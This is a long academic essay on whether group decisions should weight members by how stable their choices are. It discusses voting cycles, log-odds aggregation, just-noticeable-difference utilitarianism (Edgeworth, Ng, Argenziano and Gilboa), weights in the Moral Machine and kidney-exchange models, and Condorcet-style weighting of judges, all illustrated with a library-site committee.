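Rubinstein (1980) notes in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* that majority voting can produce a cycle, where every option loses to another by majority vote. Averaging choice probabilities does not prevent this. Suppose three members, Eva, Finn and Gita, each follow the logistic model. Eva ranks the sites A, B, C, Finn ranks them B, C, A, and Gita ranks them C, A, B. For each member, the log-odds of choosing a site over the next one in the ranking are 2, so the log-odds of choosing the best over the worst are 4.

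| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Finn | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gita | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

On average, the group picks site A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 59% of the time. These averages form a cycle even though no member's choices do, so whichever site the committee adopts, the group usually picks another over it.

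The group could instead ask members to choose from all three sites at once and rank the sites by their average probability of being chosen. This gives each site a single number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. But the ranking may depend on which sites are available. Here all three sites tie at one third, but if site C drops out, A beats B by 59% to 41%.

Adding log-odds produces no cycle in this example because all three pairs tie. The total for A over B, for instance, is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. In the logistic model, adding log-odds is the same as dividing each member's utilities by that member's noise scale and comparing the sums for each site. The advantage disappears if members' choices don't fit the model. For example, a member whose moods lead her to favour A over B, B over C and C over A would add her own cycle to the total.

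Log-odds also fail when someone is perfectly stable. If one member always picks A and another always picks B, the rule has to subtract one infinite number from another. A theorem by Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, shows how much depends on this. They assume that there are at least three options and that the choices of every member and of the group follow Luce's axiom, and they impose two further conditions:

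- The group's probability for a pair of options depends only on its members' probabilities for that pair.
- If every member picks one option over another with at least some probability, so does the group.

Under these assumptions, the group's probabilities must always be those of one particular member, a dictator, whatever the others choose. However, the proof relies on members who choose some options with certainty. If every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the group can average its members' log-odds and convert the result back into a probability, which meets all the conditions without a dictator.

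### The case for averaging

In ordinary social choice theory, the Pareto condition requires a group to prefer A to B if every member does. *Aggregation of Random Expected Utility Preferences in a Large Society* adapts this to people whose choices vary, proposing that if every member chooses one item from a menu as often as another, the group should too. The members have random expected utility, a form of the random preference model in which a person's utility function varies but she always maximises expected utility. Under the adapted condition, the group must behave as if it drew its utility function from a weighted average of its members' distributions.

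Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, reach the same kind of rule from a broader condition. Any linear statement about choice probabilities that is true of every member must also be true of the group. For example, if every member is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the group must be too, and if every member chooses z at least 10% of the time, so must the group. They prove that a group with random expected utility satisfies this condition exactly when its choice probabilities are a weighted average of its members', with the same weights for every set of options.

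The condition is stricter than it may seem. Suppose one member chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while another chooses them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both choose C 10% of the time, and averaging their probabilities keeps it at 10%, but averaging their log-odds for each pair and converting the results back into probabilities raises it to 15%.

These results support averaging followed by a lottery, rather than always choosing the option with the higher average. Every member of the library committee picks A at least 5% of the time and B at least 40% of the time, so a rule that always returned the same option would break the agreement.

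It is less clear whether a group should want a lottery. Pattanaik and Barrett argue that if everybody chooses x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3, it is not obvious that the group must always choose x. Their argument is reasonable if each member's choices vary because their tastes change, and all those tastes deserve respect. But if the members always prefer x and pick y only by mistake, a group that chose y 30% of the time would be deliberately repeating their mistakes.

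The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each member should have. Equal weights satisfy it, but so do weights that rise with a member's overall stability, as long as they stay the same from one decision to the next. To get equal weights, we have to add anonymity, the condition that the result doesn't depend on who casts which vote.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend averaging partly because it does not require us to compare how strongly people feel. In their example, 90% of one population and 30% of another prefer a to b, and each person's utilities for a and b differ by 1. Averaging with equal weights chooses a with probability (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. A planner who adds up average utilities gets 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 in favour of a and always chooses it. If people in the second population feel three times as strongly, the planner's total becomes 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 2.1 = −0.4,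 so the planner always chooses b. Averaging still gives 0.6 because nobody's choices have changed.

Since choices can't show which description is right, averaging protects against relying on the wrong one. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that if every group has some weight, the lottery achieves at least a certain fraction of the highest possible total utility, whatever the true strengths of preference. Choosing one option with certainty can do arbitrarily badly if the choice is based on a wrong guess.

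*Social Preference Ordering in a Probabilistic Voting Model*, a short paper from 1975, also proposes averaging members' probabilities and then drawing the decision at random, but for nearly the opposite reason. It lists as advantages that the rule takes account of minorities and of the intensity of preferences. The rule can reflect intensity only if members with stronger preferences have probabilities further from one half. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's argument doesn't depend on this link, so it would still hold if stability turned out to be a poor measure of intensity. But in that case it would give no reason to think that steady members deserve their greater influence.

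### Hidden weights in fitted models

Analysts can also give stable people more influence without intending to. When they fit a logit or similar model to each person's choices and assume the same noise scale for everybody, consistent respondents get larger coefficients for the features of the options. If the analysts then average the coefficients, these respondents affect the result more.

Averaging people's coefficients, like adding their log-odds, can let one very consistent person outweigh several others. For example, in a model with a normal curve, site A is one unit more convenient than site B, and B is one unit larger. Three people care only about convenience, with a coefficient of 0.5, so each picks A 69% of the time. A fourth cares only about size, with a coefficient of 2, and picks B 98% of the time. The average coefficients are 0.375 for convenience and 0.5 for size, so B scores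 higher in the combined model, even though the majority favours A and the average probability of choosing A is 52%.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied this method to about 1.3 million people. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They fitted a separate model to each person, with the same amount of normally distributed noise for everyone, then averaged the coefficients without rescaling them. The resulting system chooses the option with the highest average utility.

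Their ideal, however, was a combined model that matches the average of all the individual models' probabilities for each possible ranking of any set of options. They call this "giving equal importance to each voter". They averaged coefficients instead because they had no straightforward way to find the model closest to this ideal. In 3,000 test cases with two options each, averaging coefficients picked the same winner as their estimate of the average probabilities 98.2% of the time. With ten options, agreement fell to 95.1%.

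So the shortcut rarely changed the result in the researchers' data, but they compared it only with another rule that gives stable people more influence. They did not report how often either rule would agree with a majority vote based on each person's most frequent choice.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some Moral Machine users may have answered inconsistently, but believe that much of this noise cancels out when they combine the models. Random errors in the direction of people's coefficients may well cancel, but inconsistent answers also make the coefficients smaller, and averaging over more people doesn't reverse this. If older users clicked more carelessly than younger ones, for example, the system would give less weight to what older users cared about.

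The size of a coefficient is also a poor measure of stability when there are few answers. The average user answered about 14 questions, but the model had 23 features. Some set of coefficients will then often predict every answer correctly, and the size of the estimates depends on where the fitting procedure stops. In the researchers' simulations with only ten features, models based on 30 answers per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for 100 answers. The researchers point to later work that improves predictions by assuming that voters' coefficients come from a common distribution, although this pulls the estimates for people with few answers towards those of the group.

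We can remove the hidden weight by rescaling each person's coefficients so that their squares add up to 1, as Boerstler and colleagues did in the kidney study. The three people who care about convenience then each get a coefficient of 1 for it, and the fourth gets 1 for size. The averages are 0.75 for convenience and 0.25 for size, so the model chooses A. We could also put each person's utilities on a common range. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025) does this in a general theory of group decisions, in which the planner first normalises every member's expected utility. Either way, somebody who clicked at random has as much influence as anyone else. In a large group, such people's coefficients should mostly cancel out, but in a committee of five, these people could decide the result.

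A related problem arises when analysts treat choice probabilities as values. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system for matching kidney donors with patients by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 people to choose between simplified types of patient and used a formula like Luce's to estimate a weight for each type. When several plans matched the same number of patients, the system picked the one with the largest total weight. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the formula makes the young patient's weight nine times the old patient's. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this does not make helping the young patient nine times as valuable. If respondents answered slightly less consistently and chose the young patient 80% of the time, the ratio would be only four, although their views about the patients might be the same.

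### Elections in which parties court responsive voters

Consistent choosers can gain influence even when every vote counts equally, because politicians have a reason to pay attention to them. Economists study this with probabilistic voting models, and Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull published an influential one in 1987. In a simple version, two parties announce policies and each voter compares them. The voter may also have a fixed loyalty to one party, which policies do not affect, and random influences on the day add noise. The probability of voting for the first party is

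p = F((policy gap + loyalty) / σ)

where the policy gap is how much better the voter would do under the first party's policies.

A party that wants as many votes as possible asks how much a promise would raise this probability. Suppose a promise is worth 0.1 units of utility to each of 1,000 voters, the parties' policies are otherwise equally good for them, and F is the logistic curve.

| Voters | p before the promise | Expected extra votes |
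|---|---|---|
| No loyalty, σ = 1 | 0.50 | 25 |
| No loyalty, σ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Loyal to the party, σ = 1 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| Equally loyal, σ = 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.5 |

Among voters without a party loyalty, halving the noise in their choices doubles the number of votes a party can gain with a promise. Both parties therefore have an incentive to favour the voters with low noise, and they choose the same policies as if they gave these voters' utilities more weight. Loyal voters have little influence because a promise rarely changes how they vote. Less noise reduces their influence further by making them almost certain to support their party anyway.

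How stable voters' choices were in past elections would therefore be a bad guide to their influence in this model. Loyal voters are the most stable, but the parties compete for voters who divide their support evenly and respond strongly to policy differences.

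## Does stability show how strongly a person prefers something?

One argument for giving more weight to members with stable preferences is that their preferences are stronger. It relies on the just noticeable difference, the smallest gap in utility that a person detects with a set probability. A person almost always picks the better of two options when they are many just noticeable differences apart, but often picks the worse one when they are less than one apart. Stability therefore reflects how many of these differences separate the options. If that number measures how strongly a person prefers one option to the other, and a group should give stronger preferences more weight, then it should give more weight to members with stable preferences.

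Psychologists usually define one step as the difference in preference at which a person picks the preferred option 75% of the time. In the logistic model, that is a difference of ln 3 = 1.10 in log-odds. The three library committee members who pick site A 60% of the time prefer it by 0.37 of a step each, or 1.1 steps in total. The two who pick B 95% of the time prefer it by 2.7 steps each, or 5.4 in total. If a step counts the same for every member, the committee should choose B.

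### Counting steps, from Edgeworth to Ng

The idea that everyone's steps are equal goes back to the economist Edgeworth's 1879 article *The Hedonical Calculus*, reprinted in his book *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He wanted to turn utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness, into an exact science. His first principle of measurement was that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". By this measure, if one pleasure is ten times as many steps above zero as another, giving it to one person is as good as giving the smaller pleasure to ten. Edgeworth applied this to voting too, and thought utilitarians were less likely to approve of equal suffrage than of extra votes for people with better judgement and for those with more "capacity for happiness".

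Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz applied the idea to rankings in *Social Welfare Functions Based on Individual Rankings* (1952). They assumed that each person sorts the options into a limited number of levels and cannot tell apart two options on the same level. If moving up one level has the same ethical significance for everyone, wherever they start, the group should choose the option with the highest total when everyone's levels are added up.

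In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived the rule of adding up people's steps from a condition that resembles majority voting. Under this condition, x is better for society than y if nobody prefers y to x and at least half of the people prefer x to y. He added a small qualification for groups with an odd number of members. Suppose a change gives Iris slightly more than one step and takes slightly less than one from Hal. Iris prefers the change and Hal doesn't notice it, so it is an improvement. The same holds if they swap places. If small changes in people's utilities have only small effects on social welfare, a gain of exactly one step for Iris must therefore cancel out a loss of exactly one step for Hal.

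### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reached the same kind of rule from a condition that does not involve counting people. They describe each person by a utility function u and a threshold δ, which is greater than zero. The person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ

If the gap is no larger than δ in either direction, she has no preference. For example, she may be unable to tell two spoons of sugar from 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, and still prefer two spoons to 1.8. Her indifference is then not transitive, which textbook choice theory doesn't allow.

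The threshold gives utility a unit, which we can call a step. We can stretch or squeeze the utility function within a single step without changing any of her choices, but we can't change the number of whole steps between two options. If x is between four and five steps above y, and y is between one and two steps above z, we can reasonably say that she prefers x to y more strongly than she prefers y to z.

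Each person in the theorem receives a bundle of goods, and an allocation lists everyone's bundles. Society also has a utility function u₀ and a threshold δ₀, and it prefers one allocation to another when the gap in u₀ is greater than δ₀. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that all the utility functions are continuous and that for every bundle, each person could have another that is noticeably better and another that is noticeably worse. They then impose one condition:

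- **Consistency:** if two allocations differ only in one person's bundle, society prefers the first to the second exactly when that person does.

The theorem concerns grids of allocations in which any two of a person's utilities differ by a whole number of that person's steps. Consistency holds exactly when society's utility is a continuous function of the individual utilities that rises with each of them, and on every such grid

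u₀(x) = c + (δ₀/δ₁) × u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δₙ) × uₙ(xₙ)

where c is a constant. If we set society's threshold δ₀ to 1, society adds up each person's utility divided by that person's threshold, which is the same as counting steps.

The proof first shows that society's utility rises even when a person's improvement is too small to notice. Suppose Iris's bundle x is slightly better for her than y. Then some third bundle, w, is just over one step below x but at most one step below y. She prefers x to w, but does not prefer y to w. By Consistency, the same is true of society, so society's utility is more than δ₀ higher for x than for w, but at most δ₀ higher for y than for w. Society's utility is therefore higher for x than for y.

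If Iris's utility rises by exactly δ, she does not prefer the new bundle, so society's utility can rise by at most δ₀. If hers rises by any more than δ, she prefers the new bundle, so society's must rise by more than δ₀. Because the functions are continuous, a rise of exactly δ for Iris must raise society's utility by exactly δ₀. The same holds for every person, whatever the others have. We can therefore move between any two allocations on the grid one step at a time, adding or subtracting δ₀ at each step, and the total is the weighted sum.

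The theorem derives the addition of utilities from a condition about one person at a time, but that condition, Consistency, already assumes that people's steps are equal. Society has a single threshold, and it must respond to a change for Iris exactly when Iris does and to a change for Hal exactly when Hal does. Without the requirement that society ignore differences the person can't notice, many other rules would be possible, including weighted sums that count some people's steps more than others' and rules that don't add utilities at all. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency implicitly treats different people's steps equally, and summarise the principle as "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference).

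### Dividing the heating

Suppose Iris and Hal work in separate rooms at the library, which can pay for a total of 12 hours of heating a day across the two rooms. Each person's utility is the number of hours they get. Iris notices differences of more than one hour, while Hal notices only those of more than three. Society's threshold is 1.

| | Iris | Hal | Sum of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 6 hours = 6 steps | 6 hours = 2 steps | 8 |
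| More for Iris | 9 hours = 9 steps | 3 hours = 1 step | 10 |

Moving three hours from Hal to Iris gives her three steps and takes one from him. Society's utility rises by 2, which is more than its threshold, so society prefers the unequal division. The sum is highest, at 12, when Iris gets all the heating.

This extreme result assumes that an extra hour is worth as much to someone who already has plenty as to someone who has few. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), an earlier draft, uses a more realistic approximation, Weber's law, under which people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain percentage. If Iris notices any change above 5% and Hal any change above 15%, the sum of steps is highest when Iris gets about 74% of the hours and Hal 26%. If they were equally sensitive, they would get equal shares.

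Counting steps can also favour people who have less. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a starving person would notice a one-dollar loaf of bread, whereas somebody who already consumes $500 worth of goods a day would probably not notice one dollar more. This supports taxing rich people more heavily. In another example from the draft, two colleagues, Jim and Bob, both want the only reserved parking space. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Jim would notice an extra two steps' distance to the office but Bob would not, so Jim should get the space.

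### Why stability on one question is different

Argenziano and Gilboa's weight, 1/δ, applies to a person's whole utility scale and stays the same from one decision to the next, but a person's stability depends on which options we offer. Suppose Iris chooses between 6 and 6.5 hours of heating for herself, and Hal chooses between none and 15 hours for himself. Her options are half a step apart and his are five steps apart. In the logistic model, she picks the longer heating 63% of the time and he picks it 99.6% of the time. Hal's choice is far more stable, although an hour of heating for him gets only a third of the weight of an hour for her.

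Stability also stops being informative when the options are many steps apart.

| Steps between the options | Response stability | Stability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 1.00 |

Under the theorem, a ten-step preference counts ten times as much as a one-step preference. If the group averages choice probabilities, it counts only twice as much. Adding log-odds would match the theorem if everyone's choices followed the logistic model with a constant noise scale. But we couldn't measure the log-odds by repeating the question, because a person with a five-step preference picks the worse option only about once in 244 answers, and a person with a ten-step preference about once in 59,000. To tell these two people apart, we would have to offer options in between and count the steps from one to the next.

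Even then, the weights can depend on the probability that defines a step. If everyone follows the logistic curve, moving from 75% to 85% enlarges everyone's steps in the same proportion, so their relative weights don't change. But suppose Jo is as sensitive as Iris, except that 20% of her answers are random slips. At 75%, Jo's step is 1.33 times the size of Iris's, so her utility gets three quarters as much weight as Iris's. At 85%, it gets 64% as much. At 95%, Jo has no measurable step, because her choice probability never exceeds 90%. She would lose influence for being careless, even though her preferences are as strong as Iris's.

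The number of steps is also the utility gap divided by the noise, so Iris may have more steps than Hal because heating matters more to her or because she makes finer judgements about it. The theorem treats both cases the same way.

### Stable trifles and unstable dilemmas

People can have stable preferences about things that hardly matter. Almost all of Agranov and Ortoleva's students chose consistently on a question whose options differed by only a few cents, while participants in the kidney studies sometimes changed their minds about who should get a transplant. If stability measured importance, the students would seem to have cared more about a few cents than the participants did about a transplant.

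A defender of the argument can reply that a decision may be serious even when the options differ only slightly. If two patients have almost equal claims, someone may care very much about saving a life but only slightly prefer one patient to the other. This probably explains some of the instability in the kidney studies.

Weak preferences can't explain every case of unstable choice. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to give up her job to look after her father or find him a place in a care home, because she doesn't know how to weigh his wishes against her career. Even though she wavers, she could still lose a lot if someone chose the wrong option for her.

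Easy comparisons cause the opposite error. If rich and poor people chose between cheques for $500 and $501, both would take the larger one almost every time. Each dollar would then seem to be at least one step for everybody, and counting steps would no longer give us a reason to tax rich people more. Argenziano and Gilboa mean differences that people notice in what they consume, not differences they can read on a label. A library committee compares sites largely by reading about costs and distances, so its members might reliably notice differences that would hardly affect them in practice.

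Scores based on choice probabilities can mislead in the same way. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues designed the kidney-matching system that Noothigattu and colleagues criticised. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), they scored eight fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had had skin cancer. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that people would choose the healthy patient about 81% of the time.

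Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient more than four times as important. The score is high because respondents very rarely chose anyone else over that patient. The patient with the lowest score, a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer, got 0.0028. If we read the scores as importance, one transplant for the healthy young patient would be worth about 361 transplants for patients like this one. The scores also don't show how stable any one person's preferences are, because each respondent answered every question only once.

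When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each type of patient. Only the order of the scores mattered, because their system used them just to break ties. If a group instead added up its members' scores to settle disagreements, the sizes of the scores could also affect the decision.

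### Is a step worth the same to everyone?

Even if we could count everyone's steps exactly, giving them equal weight would be a moral choice. Argenziano and Gilboa distinguish how strongly people prefer a change from whether society should prefer it. If a change takes Iris up two steps and Hal down one, we can meaningfully say that she prefers it more strongly than he opposes it. It doesn't follow that society should prefer the change, because a society could decide to give Hal's utility more weight.

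Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, objected in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963) that Goodman and Markowitz's proposal rewards people for being sensitive, because the more sensitive person would get most of the goods. In the heating example, Iris gets all 12 hours, or 74% of them under Weber's law, because she notices smaller changes. But Hal may suffer just as much in an unheated room. His wide threshold shows that he doesn't notice small changes, but it doesn't show how much worse a cold room is for him than a warm one.

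Amartya Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that we can observe a person's levels only if the available options fall on them, so adding an option can reveal a new level and change the group's decision about the others. Suppose a committee member ranks site A just above site B, so that they seem to be one level apart for her. If two more sites become available and she places them on different levels between A and B, then A and B seem to be three levels apart, although neither has changed. Argenziano and Gilboa avoid this problem by assuming a rich set of possible bundles, but a real committee has only a few sites to choose from.

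Sen also argued that a difference of one level need not matter equally to everyone. Suppose one member sorts sites into acceptable and terrible, while another grades them from 1 to 10. The first member can add at most one level to the sum and the second can add up to nine, even though the first may have more to lose.

Ng defends adding up utilities against the broader complaint that it neglects people who are badly off. He argues that we are right to give extra weight to a poor person's income, because an extra dollar raises her utility more. The sum of utilities already includes this effect, so giving her utility extra weight as well would count it twice. This is a good reply if we have measured utility correctly, but it doesn't answer Sen's second point, that the measurement itself may leave out how much each step matters.

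Without measurements, people can use these comparisons to explain privilege, as Edgeworth did. He defined a person with a greater capacity for happiness as one who gets more pleasure from the same resources, and more extra pleasure from the same increase in resources. He concluded that maximising total happiness means giving such people more resources. He then assumed that capacity rises with evolution, and used "supposed differences of capacity" to explain the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex". He expected science to get better at measuring pleasure, but thought we could already tell roughly who had more capacity for it.

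In *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, Baccini (2025) traces this ranking to Edgeworth's first book, from 1877, where he multiplied each being's pleasure by its capacity. Edgeworth began with animals, remarking that utilitarians had never meant a famous gorilla called Mr. Pongo to "count for one". He then applied the same reasoning to groups of people, though in 1877 he still favoured equality between classes he considered close in evolution. Baccini argues that inequality was part of the theory's structure from the start, whereas the historian Peter Newman thought eugenics had spoiled a more egalitarian theory.

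Edgeworth's prejudices do not refute the idea of counting steps, since real measurements might have contradicted them. But nobody had those measurements, so anyone who could persuade others that a group felt less could use his formula to reduce that group's share.

### The wine connoisseur

Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case in which their rule seems unfair. Two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, are to be divided between a connoisseur and someone who knows little about wine. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the bottles and the beginner perceives few or none, so the sum is highest if the connoisseur gets the better one. But she may have a trained palate because she was rich enough to drink good wine for years, in which case the rule would reward her for past privilege.

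Their reply is that the example leaves out time. The beginner might learn to appreciate good wine, but only by drinking it. They sketch a model with two periods, in which a person who drinks w₁ of the good wine in the first period and w₂ in the second gets the following number of steps from it in the second:

[A + B × (1 − e^(−w₁))] × ln(1 + w₂)

A is the person's initial sensitivity to good wine, and B is how much more sensitive they can become. It may be worth giving the beginner some good wine at first, even though the connoisseur would enjoy it more, because society will then have two people who appreciate it. Argenziano and Gilboa add that the case for this is stronger when there are more future periods.

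Whether the reply works depends on the numbers. Suppose we have two bottles of good wine to divide in each period. The connoisseur has A = 1 and nothing left to learn, while the beginner has A = 0. If the beginner's B is 3, the sum is highest when he gets about a bottle and a half in the first period. If his B is only 1, the sum is highest when he gets none in that period, so he never learns. Someone who had lost his sense of smell would get no wine, however many periods there were.

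The model at least takes account of how people became sensitive. Edgeworth considered the objection that differences in capacity come from education, and dismissed it by appealing to heredity. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that tastes can be learned and suggest that present differences may result from past consumption. Similarly, a committee member who has spent years comparing public buildings may see many steps between two library sites, while one who has never had that opportunity sees few. Counting their steps today gives the first member more influence, even if a few visits would teach the second to see the same differences.

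### Private goods and shared decisions

Ng later compared Argenziano and Gilboa's result with his own and concluded that the two are effectively the same. Argenziano and Gilboa divide each person's utility by δ, so they call their rule weighted utilitarianism. Ng calls his rule unweighted because he already measures everyone's utility in steps. The two sums give the same total for any allocation.

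The conditions behind them are less alike. Argenziano and Gilboa prefer Consistency because Ng's condition counts how many people prefer each option, which seems to them to assume addition already. They also object that his condition would let society take a cent from Hal to benefit Iris, as long as Hal didn't notice. This seems deceptive to them, and the losses might become noticeable in the long run. Ng replies that their own sum also rises when one person gains more than a step and another loses less than one. He is right about the sum, but in their version the rise may be smaller than society's threshold and so not count as a preference.

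His criticism of Consistency matters more for the library committee. The condition applies when one person's bundle changes and everyone else's stays the same. It is compelling only if people care only about their own bundles and public goods stay fixed. A library site is a public good, and moving it affects everyone at once. A private change can also affect other people, as when someone buys cigarettes and smokes them near a colleague.

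Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. The proof still works, and the rule can then cover shared decisions. But Argenziano and Gilboa wanted to show that ordinary choices provide all the information we need to compare people's utilities. With Ng's change, ordinary choices are no longer enough, because we also have to know when a public decision leaves the others exactly as well off as before. He thinks experiments and indirect comparisons could supply this information in principle, but even for private goods, ordinary market data are usually too coarse to reveal people's thresholds.

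### Other evidence of strength

A group that wants to give strong preferences more weight can look for more direct evidence than stability, such as what each person has at stake. Suppose the three committee members who lean towards site A would each have to travel 20 minutes further to reach B. They waver because they aren't sure how to weigh the journey against B's larger reading room. The other two live equally close to both sites and always pick B because they like the building. Weighting votes by stability would favour B, even though the three members who lean towards A have more to lose.

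The committee can check travel times on a map without asking anybody the same question ten times. We already decide many cases this way. In the parking example, we can see that Jim needs the space more than Bob does without measuring either man's threshold. But someone has to decide which consequences count and how to compare different kinds of loss. A person may also care deeply about a site for reasons that aren't on any list of consequences, such as her parents having met there.

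Willingness to pay puts different reasons on a single scale, but it depends on wealth. A rich member might offer £100 for a one-step improvement, while a poor member could afford only £5. In their draft, Argenziano and Gilboa describe competitive markets as maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow the principle of one dollar, one vote. A committee that relied on payments would give its richest members more influence.

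Rankings of three or more options give some information about strength of preference. The Borda rule gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. With four options, first place earns three points and last place earns none. In an example from Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy*, two voters put option w third and option x last, while a third voter puts x first and w last. The majority prefers w to x by two votes to one, but x beats w by three Borda points to two because the third voter ranks them so far apart. The rule assumes that a one-place difference in ranking reflects the same strength of preference for everyone, much like assuming that everyone's noticeable steps are equal. It also has Sen's problem with added options.

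Nitzan and Nitzan describe another approach, storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005. Members who face a series of decisions can save votes on the decisions that matter less to them and use them on the ones that matter more. A member who cares little about the library's opening hours could save that vote and cast two for her preferred site. A member with no strong feelings about the site would have no reason to save a vote for it, however consistently she preferred one site. The committee would learn how much the site matters to each member compared with her other concerns, and everyone would start with the same number of votes.

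## Does stability show that a person's judgement is more reliable?

Suppose the library committee has to judge which of two sites is less likely to flood. Every member wants the drier site, and only one answer is correct. A member who keeps giving the same answer may understand drainage better than one who wavers. If so, giving her answer more weight would make the committee more likely to choose correctly.

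Nitzan and Paroush studied decisions of this kind in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Their group members share an objective but differ in how well they can identify the best way to achieve it. The argument from reliability is much weaker when tastes conflict. If two members like the building at site B and three want the shorter journey to site A, they have different objectives, and nobody has made a mistake.

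Many decisions involve both facts and tastes. The committee could give more weight to the better judges of flood risk when it estimates that risk, then let everyone vote equally on the site. A question about tastes can also have a correct answer. If the committee has to choose the site that most residents would prefer, a member can be wrong about which site that is, whatever her own preference. For decisions without an obvious right answer, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, similarly suggest defining the correct choice as the one that an infinitely large population would make by majority vote.

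### The best weights for independent judges

Let q be the probability that a judge gives the correct answer. Ana, who has q = 0.9, says that site A is drier, while Ben, who has q = 0.6, says that site B is. Suppose that the two sites were equally likely beforehand to be the drier one and that the judges' errors are independent. If A is drier, the probability of these two answers is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If B is drier, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The odds in favour of A are therefore 6 to 1.

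Each judge who says A multiplies the odds in favour of A by q/(1−q), and each judge who says B divides them by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction:

ln(odds for A) = sum of ln(q/(1−q)) over judges who say A − sum of ln(q/(1−q)) over judges who say B

The group has the best chance of being right if it chooses A whenever the total is positive. Each judge's optimal weight is therefore ln(q/(1−q)), the same as in the log-odds rule for combining preferences, but with q in place of p. We can estimate p by repeating a question, but to estimate q we also need to know the right answers.

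A judge with q = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with q = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. One judge at 0.9 outweighs five at 0.6, because her odds of 9 exceed their combined odds of 1.5⁵ = 7.6. She doesn't outweigh six, whose combined odds are 11.4.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two judges who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best judges alone. With the optimal weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best judges when they agree, and otherwise goes with the majority of the other three.

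A judge's optimal weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on who else is in the group. In another of their examples, three judges have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the third should decide alone because her weight exceeds the other two judges' weights combined. If the first judge's accuracy rises to 0.65, simple majority becomes optimal.

Judges who are equally accurate should have equal weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem for this case by the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. If independent judges are each right with the same probability q, and q is above one half, a majority is more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When q is 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If q is below one half, the majority's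 accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows. Shapley and Grofman say that simple majority may be close to optimal in large groups even when accuracy varies.

These results can fail if the judges' errors are related. Suppose two members with q = 0.9 both rely on the same flood survey and always agree. Their two votes carry no more information than one, but if the group counts both in full, they can outweigh ten members with q = 0.6 instead of five. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such people as a bloc and weighting the bloc by its accuracy. They also describe an extreme case in which one of three judges is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group should choose the opposite.

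### Stable but wrong

Stability can show the size of the optimal weight for a judge's vote, but not whether that weight should be positive or negative. A judge who is right 30% of the time on a question is as stable as one who is right 70% of the time, since both give their usual answer in 70% of repetitions. Their optimal weights are −0.85 and 0.85, so the group should treat the first judge's vote for A as evidence for B.

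A member who describes every site as safe is perfectly stable too. If half the sites are safe, she is right half the time, but her answers don't help the committee tell safe sites from unsafe ones.

Low stability limits how accurate a judge can be. On any one question, she cannot give the correct answer more often than she gives her most common answer, so her average accuracy cannot exceed her average response stability. A judge whose response stability averages 70% is right at most 70% of the time. A judge who never changes her answers could be right on every question, on some, or on none.

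Suppose the library committee's choice probabilities describe how often each member names each site as the drier one. If A is drier, the three members who pick it 60% of the time are fairly good judges, and the two who pick B 95% of the time are very bad ones. If B is drier, those two are excellent judges and the other three are worse than chance. Because the members lean in opposite directions, they can't all be right more often than wrong.

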